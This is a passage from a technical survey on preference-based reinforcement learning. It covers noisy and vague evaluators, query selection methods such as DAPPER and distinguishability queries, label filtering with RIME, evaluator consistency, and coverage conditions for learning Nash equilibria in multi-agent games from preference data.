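| Walker2d | 3,703 / 3,533 | 949 / 738 | 3,959 / 2,962 |

LEOS-IL performed nearly as well as GAIL trained only on optimal data, and sometimes better. When expertise varied widely, its estimates of each person's level of expertise were off by less than 0.004 on average. When everyone's level was between 0.05 and 0.15, the average error was between 0.03 and 0.13, about as large as the levels. On Ant, almost half of the pairs that the first stage labelled optimal were not optimal. The second stage reduced that share to about 2%.

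This correction relied on the true average expertise, which would normally be unknown. Pan and colleagues used it to set the fixed fraction of the data that the second stage keeps as its optimal set. In the low-expertise test on Ant, the true average was 10%, but the first stage's estimates averaged about 20%. When they tried 20% as the fraction, the return fell from 5,932 to 1,757, not far above plain GAIL. Using 5% did almost no harm. Underestimating the share of good data was the safer error here, as it was for COMPILER-E's estimate of $\alpha$.

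Pan and colleagues did not compare their method against COMPILER, and their demonstrators differ too much from Cai's for a comparison of raw returns. As a percentage of the return of GAIL trained only on expert data, COMPILER reached 77% on HalfCheetah, 99% on Swimmer and 96% on Walker2d, and LEOS-IL reached 80%, 80% and 84%. Both methods used pools with about 10% expert data, but the pools and the kinds of supervision differed, so these percentages can't establish which method is better.

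Pan and colleagues describe their setting as more general because it needs no comparisons. But it requires each demonstration to be labelled with the person who gave it, and those people must differ in skill. If all six demonstrators acted optimally 30% of the time, their datasets would be identical mixtures, and the classifier could learn nothing about quality from their identities. Vague comparisons of complete expert and non-expert trajectories from the same pool would still produce piles that are 51% and 9% expert.

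## Choosing comparisons that people can answer

Evaluators give vague answers partly because of the questions they receive. *Active learning* chooses each new question by how much information its answer is expected to add to the reward model. The usual rules favour pairs for which the model's prediction is uncertain, and people often cannot say which option in those pairs is better.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained simulated robots from human answers. They fitted several reward models to the same data and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but they reported that these pairs "often look identical to humans". This is probably because a flexible network can turn a tiny difference in the robot's joint positions into a large difference in reward, so one model might give the first clip a 90%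 chance of being preferred while another gives it 10%.

Hejna and Sadigh added a button for skipping a question and chose more of the questions at random. Even with simulated answers, which don't depend on what a person can see, selecting questions by disagreement helped only on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others.

### How close should a pair be?

For a fixed difference in features, the Fisher information in a Bradley–Terry answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the better option wins. $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the two rewards are equal. Suppose that nobody can answer when the gap between the rewards is below 1, and that the learner discards unanswered questions. Closer pairs then give the learner no information, and the best gap is 1, where $p(1-p)$ is about 0.197.

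The table compares these two cases with a Rao–Kupper evaluator who has $\kappa = 3$ and so calls equal options a tie half the time. In the last column, the learner knows $\kappa$ and records the ties.

| Reward gap | Every question answered | No answers below 1, discarded | Ties recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.281 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
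| 3 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.113 |

Recording "cannot tell" makes close pairs useful again because the answer limits the size of the gap. If the learner knows only that a gap lies between −2 and 2, and the evaluator has a sharp threshold of 1, "cannot tell" narrows the range to between −1 and 1. The most useful pairs are those for which the learner doesn't know whether the person will be able to answer. (This assumes that people who lack the time or knowledge to judge have a separate button.)

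A learner that discards unanswered questions should aim for a gap above the threshold, because it can only estimate the gap before asking. If the threshold is 1 and the estimates have a standard error of 0.5, aiming for a gap of 1 leaves half the questions unanswered. Aiming for about 1.6 gives almost 50% more information per question.

The best gap is even larger if the learner can create its own examples. To learn the weight on politeness, it can compare two replies that differ greatly in politeness and in nothing else. The information about that weight is proportional to $\Delta^2 p(1-p)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The $\Delta^2$ factor appears because a larger difference in politeness makes the weight easier to measure. The information is greatest at a gap of about 2.4, where people choose the better reply 92% of the time, so a threshold of 1 doesn't exclude the best comparison.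 *Active Reward Modeling*, by Shen, Sun and Ton, also recommends moderate reward differences for language-model data, balanced with exploration of different kinds of responses.

Close pairs also take longer to judge. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 31,854 choices by 25 people, who picked which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. At those speeds, a close pair would have to be about 1.6 times as informative as an easy one to provide as much information per second. *Beyond Labels* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the expected information from a question by its expected response time. The best question in its word-sentiment task changed with the assumed response times, so a project should time people on its own interface.

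### DAPPER: making behaviours that people can tell apart

Choosing better pairs from a pool doesn't help if everything in the pool looks alike. This often happens in preference-based training, because each policy is a slightly updated version of the last. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, address the problem by training a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model. They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, and repeated three steps:

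1. Train a new policy on a mixture of two rewards. One is the reward learned from preferences. The other is the predicted probability that a person could judge between the new policy and earlier ones. The second reward has a weight of 0.6.
2. Pair the new policy with earlier policies and ask ten questions. A person can prefer either clip or answer that they can't decide.
3. Fit the reward model to the decisive answers. Fit a second network, the *discriminator*, to predict which pairs will get a decisive answer.

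The discriminator also influences which earlier policy appears in a question. If it gives policy $x$ a score of $D_x$, the probability of choosing that policy is proportional to $e^{\alpha D_x}$. A large $\alpha$ makes easy comparisons more likely.

The discriminator has to learn how clear a person's preference between two clips is, rather than how different the clips look. If the ideal body height is 45 cm, a robot at 37 cm looks very different from one at 53 cm, but both are 8 cm off and a person may have no preference between them. Kadokawa and colleagues therefore define *preference discriminability* as the difference between the two robots' distances from the ideal. Each distance combines errors in height and tilt, both rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

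In a test of how people handle such pairs, five participants answered the same 105 questions. Each question had a reference video of the ideal posture and two candidates. Participants answered "Can't decide" on about 60% of the questions with the lowest discriminability, and never when it was above 0.4. When they chose a candidate, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of discriminability, and always when it was above 0.3.

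In the training experiments, a program replaced the participants. It gave no preference below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and always picked the better robot above it. With equal tilt, the first two thresholds correspond to height differences of about 11 and 17 cm. At 0.4, a difference in height alone never produces a preference, because the allowed heights run only from 25 to 65 cm. The program therefore gave less information about close pairs than the participants, who answered about 40% of even the closest pairs and were usually right.

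Kadokawa and colleagues counted the questions each method needed to bring a policy's distance from the ideal below 0.02, which is about 1 cm of height. They stopped at 2,000 questions. DAPPER needed hundreds, about a tenth as many as earlier methods. At the 0.4 threshold, the standard method with a single policy didn't reach the target within the limit. Removing the discriminator's reward from DAPPER more than tripled the number of questions it needed.

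An evaluator who misses a difference of 17 cm can still teach a robot to stand within 1 cm of the right height, partly because comparing it with a very bad example is a precise test. If one robot is 20 cm too tall and the threshold is 17 cm, the program prefers the other robot only if that one is within 3 cm of the ideal. Real evaluators have less sharp thresholds, so they would locate the ideal less precisely.

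DAPPER's advantage comes only partly from asking answerable questions. It still beat the single-policy method when the threshold was zero and the program could answer every question, so training fresh policies helps by itself. The weighting of questions probably contributes little, and the reward for distinguishable behaviour probably matters much more. Kadokawa and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.001$, which under their printed formula makes the easiest comparison at most 0.1% more likely than the hardest. They found that larger values produced more answerable questions but selected too narrow a range of them.

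The method also worked with labels from OpenAI's GPT-5, although it rarely chose "Can't decide" by itself. The researchers told it to give that answer when a statistical test on three frames per video found no significant difference. With DAPPER, 24% of questions got no preference and 85% of the labels were correct. With the single-policy method, 47% of questions got no preference, 62% of the labels were correct, and the robot learned almost nothing.

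Retraining from scratch took most of the 13 to 14 minutes per round, while ten human answers would take about 70 seconds. DAPPER still finished in about half the time of the fastest single-policy version, but retraining a large language model after every few questions would be impractical. *CLARIFY* (2025) instead selects clear pairs from a fixed dataset. It trains a network to place good and poor clips far apart and favours pairs with a large distance between them. In its tests, people found the clips in the selected pairs easier to tell apart.

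For language models, *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measures how distinguishable two responses are by the difference between their scores from an AI judge. It repeats the measurement with a second judge. This is a sensible check because a judge that fails to detect a difference would score both responses the same.

### Asking which of two pairs is easier to judge

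DAPPER reduces the number of unanswerable questions, but each preference still shows only which option is better, not by how much. This can mislead when some comparisons matter more than others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which language model B beats model A on two of three prompts, but A corrects a critical medical error on the third. B wins more comparisons, although A is more useful overall.

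*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *distinguishability query*, which gathers information about the strength of a preference without requiring a number. The evaluator sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then gives a preference between the two trajectories in that pair only.

Suppose the pairs are (A, B) and (C, D), and the evaluator finds the first easier and prefers A to B. If a larger reward gap always makes a pair easier, the answer means that

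$$r_A - r_B \ge |r_C - r_D|.$$

In a distinguishability query, the evaluator judges which pair of trajectories has the larger gap instead of saying whether C is better than D. Two ordinary questions about the same four trajectories would show which trajectory is better in each pair, but one of those answers might be close to random.

Pairs that share an option show why this is useful. Suppose an evaluator who never makes mistakes ranks three behaviours A, B, C from best to worst. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit this order as well as rewards of 10, 9 and 0. If the evaluator finds (A, B) easier to judge than (B, C), then

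$$r_A - r_B > r_B - r_C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{r_A + r_C}{2} > r_B .$$

Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, and prefers an even chance of A or C to a certainty of B. A policy that produces A half the time and C half the time is then better than one that always produces B. The ranking alone does not show which policy is better, and reinforcement learning faces such choices constantly because it maximizes average reward. If the learner sets the reward of C to 0 and that of A to 1, the person's preference places the reward of B below 0.5. Further comparisons with options of known reward can narrow the range. Even then, the rewards are determined only up to an added constant and a change of scale.

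Feng and colleagues choose questions by balancing the information they expect from an answer against how easy the question is to answer. *Comparing Comparisons* reports that the selected questions were easier for people to answer and that learning was faster and needed less data, especially on classical control tasks, where the strength of preferences matters most for choosing a policy. The evaluator has to watch four clips to give one preference and one judgement of ease, so the format should be compared with two ordinary questions rather than one.

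The main weakness is that a pair can be easy to compare for reasons unrelated to the reward gap. Two short replies in plain English are easier to compare than two long proofs, even if one proof is far better. Drawing both pairs from the same prompt and using replies of similar length would reduce the problem. Asking which pair has the larger difference in quality would also reduce it, though that question may be harder to answer.

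Other signals of preference strength don't require asking people another question. *ResponseRank* uses response times, agreement between annotators and ratings, and it emphasizes response times because they are readily available. In the experiment with rotated bars, though, a response time carried only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, and the choice itself carried essentially none. It would take roughly 30 response times to supply one bit.

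In a robot study reported in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users found it slightly but consistently harder to mark the strength of a preference on a scale than to choose one of two options or press an "About Equal" button.

### What easy pairs leave out

A learner that selects only easy comparisons may never learn finer distinctions. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) orders the pairs in UltraFeedback by the difference between the two responses' AI-assigned scores. In one of the easiest pairs, the prompt is an instruction to reply "OK". One response does so and scores 10, while the other offers to help and scores 2. A reward model can get thousands of such pairs right without learning to tell a good explanation from a slightly better one.

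Suppose a correct answer adds 2 to the reward and a clear style adds 0.3. With a threshold of 1, people can't compare two correct replies that differ only in style, but the learner can still ask them to compare a correct reply with an incorrect one. If answers above the threshold follow Bradley–Terry, the correct reply wins 91% of the time when it has the clearer style and 85% of the time when the incorrect reply has the clearer style. The learner would need about 210 answers of each kind to separate these rates by two standard errors. But if the evaluator is always right above the threshold, both rates are 100%, and the learner can't infer the value of style from these comparisons, however many it collects.

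Making the small difference larger often takes less effort. The learner can ask people to compare a clear, correct reply with a correct reply so badly written that the gap exceeds the threshold. This works if value rises steadily with clarity, which the learner should test on replies of intermediate clarity. Choosing a fixed share of the questions at random, as Hejna and Sadigh did, also helps, because a selection rule alone might exclude an entire kind of comparison.

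A held-out set of close pairs shows whether the reward model has learned the fine distinctions. The labels have to come from people who can see the differences, such as specialists with enough time, or from an objective test. If the specialists are right 80% of the time, even a perfect reward model will agree with them on only about 80% of the pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for close and easy pairs prevents good results on the easy pairs from hiding failures on the close ones.

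### Filters that remove true answers

A learner can also ask hard questions and try to remove wrong answers afterwards. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this by computing a loss for each answer, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to that answer. It keeps answers with a low loss, drops those with a higher loss, and reverses those with a very high loss.

If the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$, the model gives each correct label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A wrong label therefore has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least about $-\log\rho + \rho/2$, which RIME uses as the lower threshold. With $\rho = 0.3$ the threshold is 1.35, so the filter keeps only labels to which the model gives a probability of at least 26%. RIME adds a tolerance that shrinks during training, because the model can give correct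 labels a low probability when it encounters new kinds of behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated robot tasks. A program answered the comparisons and reversed a fixed share of the correct answers, regardless of the reward gap. RIME outperformed earlier methods under these conditions, which match the constant-error evaluator, but its filter suits other evaluators less well.

An evaluator who guesses on close pairs makes mistakes where the model predicts about a 50% chance for each option. The loss on those mistakes is about 0.69, well below the cutoff of 1.35, so the filter keeps them. With a Bradley–Terry evaluator, the filter can also remove answers that are needed to estimate the reward gap. At a gap of 2, the worse option should win 12% of the time. If the filter drops all of those answers, the remaining data are unanimous and the fitted gap can grow without limit.

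The most serious errors occur when the reward model is wrong. Suppose longer replies won almost all the early comparisons, and a labeller then prefers a short correct reply to a long incorrect one. The model gives this preference a probability of 3%. If the upper threshold is 3, RIME reverses labels with a probability below 5%, so it reverses this one and trains the model to prefer the incorrect reply. The risk is greatest early in training. RIME initially trains the reward model to favour unfamiliar states, so the model's first predictions reflect novelty rather than anyone's preferences.

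A simple check is to show the original labellers a random sample of the pairs that the filter dropped or reversed, without their earlier answers. If they repeat their original answer on 70 of 100 reversed pairs, the filter is mostly reversing real preferences. A second labeller should judge the same pairs, because the first may repeat a misunderstanding. Until this check is complete, giving suspicious labels less weight is safer than reversing them.

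### Testing whether evaluators are consistent

Repeated questions also measure an evaluator's reliability directly. If someone independently picks the same option with probability $p$ each time, two answers agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 .$$

Agreement of 68% thus corresponds to $p = 0.8$, and 50% corresponds to guessing. Agreement should be lower for pairs with similar rewards, so a single average over all pairs is a poor measure of the evaluator. At a reward gap of 2, even an ideal Bradley–Terry evaluator agrees with their own earlier answer only 79% of the time. The repeats should also swap the order of the two options, so that position bias isn't mistaken for consistency.

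The time between repeats also matters. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) studied 50 people who continuously scored computer agents while the agents learned three games. The same person gave very different scores to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to pursue the goal. Their evidence, a visual map of similar game clips, cannot fully rule out random scoring or small differences between clips that matter in the game.

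One method compares only scores given within the same five seconds and treats differences below 5% of the scoring range as ties. This limits the effect of changing standards, but it cannot show which standard is right. Repeating some pairs after a minute and others at the end of the session can help show why an evaluator's answers are inconsistent. Low agreement after a minute suggests noise or guessing. High agreement after a minute but low agreement at the end suggests fatigue or a change of standard, in which case the evaluator should say which answer still reflects what they want.

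## What preference data must cover when several agents interact

The methods so far train a single agent. With several agents, the data also have to show whether any one of them would gain by changing its own behaviour.

### Markov games and the Nash gap

A *Markov game* is a sequential decision problem in which several agents act at once and each has its own reward. Suppose two robots carry parcels through a warehouse with one narrow aisle. The state is the location of every robot and parcel. At each step, both robots see the state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and the two actions determine each robot's reward, which might be the number of parcels it delivers, and the probabilities of the next state. The episode ends after $H$ steps.

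A *joint policy* $\pi = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)$ gives each of the $m$ agents a rule for choosing its action in each state. Write $V_i^{\pi}$ for agent $i$'s expected total reward, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of all the other agents. A joint policy is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can increase its own expected reward by changing only its own policy. The *Nash gap* measures how far a joint policy is from an equilibrium:

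$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})} - V_i^{\pi}\Big].$$

If robot A earns 10 and could earn 11 by changing its own policy, while robot B earns 8 and could earn 8.5, the Nash gap is 1.5. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

### One label per agent or one per team

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set the task of finding a Nash equilibrium from a fixed dataset of preferences. Each record contains two joint trajectories, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and one binary label for each agent. Agent $i$'s label follows a Bradley–Terry model based on that agent's own total reward:

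$$P(y_i = 1\mid\tau,\tau') = \sigma\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H r_i(s_h,\mathbf a_h) - \sum_{h=1}^H r_i(s_h',\mathbf a_h')\Big),$$

where $\mathbf a_h$ is the list of all agents' actions at step $h$, and $y_i = 1$ means that agent $i$ does better in $\tau$.

Suppose robot A delivers five parcels in $\tau$ and robot B delivers one. In $\tau'$, A delivers two and B delivers three. If each parcel adds 1 to the reward of the robot that delivers it, A's label favours $\tau$ with probability 95% and B's label favours $\tau'$ with probability 88%. A single label for the whole team would favour $\tau$ with probability 73%, because the team delivers six parcels in $\tau$ and five in $\tau'$.

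Team labels can identify only the total reward. Swapping the credit for A's and B's deliveries would fit the labels equally well but change which robot gains by deviating. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the total is always the same, so a team label is equally likely to favor either option. At the other extreme, if all agents share one reward, a single label is enough, and $m$ labels are $m$ noisy measurements of that reward.

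Separate labels for each agent can put their rewards on different scales, because Bradley–Terry measures reward in units of the evaluator's inconsistency. If the person who labels for robot B answers more erratically, the fitted rewards for B are smaller, and B's potential gains count for less in the Nash gap. Rescaling one agent's rewards leaves the exact equilibria unchanged, but it can change which of two approximate equilibria has the smaller gap.

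### Nash learning from human feedback is a different problem

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, also look for a Nash equilibrium in preference data, but their "players" are candidate policies for one language model. Two policies each answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The goal is the policy with the best worst case:

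$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'} P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The two payoffs always add up to 1, and the solution wins at least half the time against any competitor. Only one system is deployed. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, call it the main agent and its opponent an "enhancer", meant to help the main agent learn.

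The method addresses cycles in one population's preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, 30% of people prefer reply B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B, and each group chooses at random when comparing the other pairs. B then beats A 65% of the time, A beats C 67.5% of the time, and C beats B 67.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives A the highest score, so a policy that maximizes it always answers A, even though B usually beats A. The Nash policy answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%, and no reply beats it more than half the time.

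In the warehouse, both robots keep operating and affect each other's rewards. Each robot has its own Bradley–Terry reward, and the difficulty is that these rewards can conflict, even when no one's preferences contain a cycle.

### Three degrees of coverage

Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent's reward and the transition probabilities are linear in known features $\phi(s,\mathbf a)$ of the state and the joint action. Two matrices measure what the dataset $D$ contains:

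$$\Sigma^r = \lambda I + \sum_{(\tau,\tau')\in D}\big(\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\big)\big(\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\big)^\top,$$

$$\Sigma^{P}_h = \lambda I + \sum_{(\tau,\tau')\in D}\Big[\phi(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\phi(s_h,\mathbf a_h)^\top + \phi(s_h',\mathbf a_h')\phi(s_h',\mathbf a_h')^\top\Big].$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is one long vector of the features of all $H$ steps. $\Sigma^r$ is the comparison covariance from the single-agent case, except that it sums over comparisons instead of averaging them and adds a small term $\lambda I$. It measures how well the labels determine the rewards. $\Sigma^P_h$ measures how well the trajectories determine what happens after step $h$.

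The matrices can differ a lot. If both trajectories in every comparison pass through the same aisle at the same step, the data show where the aisle leads, but its reward cancels out. Nika, Mandal and colleagues point out in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) that ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the condition on transitions, because its datasets record the rewards.

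The total uncertainty about a joint policy is

$$U_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{h=1}^H\Big[\big\|\bar\phi_h(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\big\|_{(\Sigma^r)^{-1}} + \big\|\phi(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\big\|_{(\Sigma^P_h)^{-1}}\Big],$$

where $\bar\phi_h$ contains the features of step $h$ in their place within the long vector, with zeros elsewhere. A small value means that the data are informative about what happens under $\pi$. For a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$, Zhang and colleagues define three kinds of coverage:

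| Coverage | Quantity that must be small | What the data have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | $U_D(\pi^*)$ | The equilibrium |
| Unilateral | $\max_{i,\pi_i} U_D(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})$ | The equilibrium and every joint policy in which exactly one agent departs from it |
| Uniform | $\max_\pi U_D(\pi)$ | Every joint policy |

### Covering the equilibrium alone is not enough

With a single agent, preference data need only single-policy coverage, as Zhu and colleagues showed. This is enough because a pessimistic agent can avoid behaviour that the data don't cover. In a game, however, it can't stop other agents from trying such behaviour. A joint policy is an equilibrium only if no agent would gain by deviating from it, and data from the equilibrium alone aren't enough to check this because they contain no deviations.

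Zhang and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that single-policy coverage is insufficient. For any algorithm, there is a game and a dataset covering the game's equilibrium for which the algorithm's output has a Nash gap of at least 0.5. Their proof uses a pair of zero-sum games in which each player has two actions and acts once. The tables show the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses the same amount.

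| Game 1 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

| Game 2 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

In Game 1, row 1 always gives the row player 0.5 more than row 2, and column 1 always leaves the column player 0.5 better off than column 2, so the equilibrium is (1,1). In Game 2, both advantages are reversed, so the equilibrium is (2,2).

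Suppose the dataset compares only (1,1) with (2,2). It covers the equilibrium of both games. But each player gets the same reward in both cells, so in either game each label is equally likely to favor either cell, and we can't tell from the labels which game the players are in, however many we collect.

Let the learned policy play row 1 with probability $p$ and column 1 with probability $q$. In Game 1, the row player could gain $(1-p)/2$ by always playing row 1, and the column player could gain $(1-q)/2$ by always playing column 1. In Game 2 they could gain $p/2$ and $q/2$. The Nash gaps are

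$$\text{Game 1: } 1-\frac{p+q}{2},\qquad \text{Game 2: } \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

They add up to 1 for every policy, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Choosing both actions by coin flip gives 0.5 in each game, and no policy has a better worst case.

Zhang and colleagues also give a more general argument, by reduction from learning with actual rewards. Suppose an algorithm could find equilibria from preferences with single-policy coverage. Anyone with a dataset of actual rewards and the same coverage could use those rewards to simulate Bradley–Terry labels and then run the algorithm. No such algorithm can exist, because single-policy coverage is insufficient even when the data record rewards, as Cui and Du (2022) had already proved in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* and Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*.

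Cui and Du also proved that leaving out a single deviation can be enough to prevent learning. They used another pair of two-by-two games and a dataset with unlimited data on three of the four cells:

| Cell | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,2) | (2,1), not in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row player's reward | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 or 1 |

If the missing reward is 0, the equilibrium is (1,1), and the data lack only the row player's deviation. If it is 1, the equilibrium is (2,2), and the data lack only the column player's deviation. Every algorithm has a Nash gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games. Cui and Du conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage guarantees learning in zero-sum games. This is a worst-case result, so a particular dataset may still suffice if something else is known about the game.

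The features can supply such knowledge. In Games 1 and 2, the reward happens to be the sum of a row effect and a column effect. If the features encode this, comparing (1,1) with (2,2) and with (1,2) determines both effects, and therefore the reward of (2,1), which appears in no comparison. The comparisons must cover the right directions in feature space, which they can do without including every cell.

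### Covering every one-agent deviation is enough

Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues states that with unilateral coverage, an algorithm can find an approximate Nash equilibrium. The algorithm doesn't need to know which equilibrium the data cover. It adapts a method from Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, which used recorded rewards:

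1. Fit each agent's reward to that agent's labels by maximum likelihood, and form a set of reward weights that contains the true ones with high probability.
2. For every state and joint action, take the lowest and highest rewards that this set allows.
3. For each joint policy $\pi$ and each agent $i$, work backwards from the last step to calculate a pessimistic value $\underline V_i^{\pi}$ for following $\pi$. Use the low rewards, and subtract a penalty where the transitions are uncertain.
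4. Calculate an optimistic value $\overline V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$ for the agent's best policy against the others. Use the high rewards, and add a bonus where the transitions are uncertain.
5. Return the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap, $\sum_i\big[\overline V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}} - \underline V_i^{\pi}\big]$.

Suppose the true game is Game 1 and the data contain enough comparisons of (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) to determine the rewards there. We know only that the row player's reward at (2,2) is between 0 and 1. For (1,1), both deviations are in the data and neither raises the deviating player's reward, so the estimated gap is 0. For (2,2), each player might be getting the worst possible reward while a deviation would bring the best possible one. The estimated gap is therefore 2, compared with a true gap of 1, so the algorithm returns (1,1).

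The proof has two parts. First, the estimated gap of any policy is at least its true gap, with high probability, because the algorithm underestimates the value of staying and overestimates the value of leaving. Second, the returned policy has the smallest estimated gap, so its estimated gap is no larger than that of $\pi^*$. The true gap of $\pi^*$ is zero, which means that its estimated gap consists entirely of estimation error. That error arises only along $\pi^*$ and the policies in which one agent deviates from it. Hence

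$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\hat\pi) \le 4mC\,\max_{i,\pi_i} U_D(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i}),$$

where $C$ is of order $dH$ up to logarithmic factors, and $d$ is the number of features. (The printed theorem omits the factor $m$, which comes from adding up the agents' errors.)

Both theorems need a correction, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards. With $\lambda = 1$ and one feature per cell, the reward part of $U_D(\pi^*)$ in the example for Theorem 1 stays above 0.7 for any number of comparisons, although the formal statement requires it to fall below any chosen constant. Even comparing all four cells with each other leaves the reward part at 0.5 or more, so the bound in Theorem 2 doesn't shrink to zero as it should.

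The conclusions still hold, because adding the same amount to all of an agent's rewards doesn't affect whether it would gain by deviating. Nika and colleagues solve the problem by measuring coverage by differences, much as Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector. They compare the features of each one-agent deviation with those of the policies that generated the data, and require the dataset to vary enough in every direction in which the two differ. When no labels are corrupted, their bound on the Nash gap falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons.

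### Why the algorithm is impractical

Zhang and colleagues say the algorithm behind Theorem 2 is not computationally efficient. Its last step searches over all joint policies. With two agents, two actions each, ten states and five steps, there are already $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, deterministic joint policies.

Cui and Du note that their version also has to enumerate policies in the worst case. A much better search is unlikely to exist for games in general, because even when all the rewards are known, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for the PPAD class of problems. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, with efficient algorithms from Zhong and colleagues and from Cui and Du. For other games, Nika and colleagues also offer a faster algorithm that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker target.

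### How much data unilateral coverage requires

Suppose $m$ agents each choose one of $A$ actions in a one-step game, and the equilibrium assigns one definite action to every agent. If each joint action has its own feature, unilateral coverage requires data on $1+m(A-1)$ joint actions, while uniform coverage requires data on all $A^m$.

| Agents | Actions each | Equilibrium alone | With all one-agent deviations | All joint actions |
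|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 28 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 41 | 9,765,625 |

The dataset must include each of these joint actions, and its comparisons must link every deviation to the equilibrium, directly or through other options. If the dataset compares (1,2) only with (2,1), it doesn't show whether either is better than (1,1) for the player who would deviate.

The saving is smaller when the equilibrium involves random choices. In rock–paper–scissors, each player picks each action a third of the time at equilibrium, so the equilibrium covers all nine joint actions and unilateral coverage is no easier than uniform coverage. The saving also shrinks in longer games, because a deviation can lead to states that never occur at equilibrium. If robot A blocks the aisle at the second step, the data must cover everything A might do from there while robot B follows its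 equilibrium policy.

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers it infeasible in large games for the data to fully cover a policy and every deviation from it by a single agent. It therefore treats coverage as a matter of degree and, among solutions that seem stable in the data, prefers those more certain to be stable in the real game.

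Testing a proposed equilibrium takes fewer labels than finding one. With ten agents and five actions each, there are 40 deviations to compare with the proposed policy. Each comparison needs a label only from the agent that deviates, since the others' opinions don't affect whether it would gain. Repeating each comparison many times can show whether the policy is stable. Collecting labels from all ten agents would take ten times as many answers.

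A similar condition appears in Nash learning from human feedback. Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the main agent's Nash policy against every possible opponent, which they compare to unilateral coverage. They doubt that real language-model data meet this condition, because long responses make policies very different. They cite a training run in which the average ratio between the trained and initial models' response probabilities exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma family.

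### Is a Nash equilibrium the right target?

A game can have several equilibria, and the Nash gap doesn't distinguish between them. In a zero-sum game they all have the same value, but in other games their values can differ widely. Suppose two robots earn 2 each if both use a new traffic system, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they use different systems. Both using the old system is an equilibrium, because a robot that switches alone earns nothing. Both using the new one is also an equilibrium, and each robot earns twice as much.

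Zhang and colleagues' algorithm tends to return the equilibrium that the data cover better. If nearly all the recordings come from the old system, the rewards of the new one are uncertain, so its estimated gap is large and the algorithm returns the old system, even if no evaluator preferred it. Designers who care which equilibrium they get should collect comparisons around each plausible one, then use the agents' rewards to choose among those with small estimated gaps. If the robots are trained separately, their designers also have to agree on the choice, because a pair with one robot from each equilibrium would earn nothing.

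An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. Suppose each robot can yield at the aisle or push in:

| | B yields | B pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A pushes in | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

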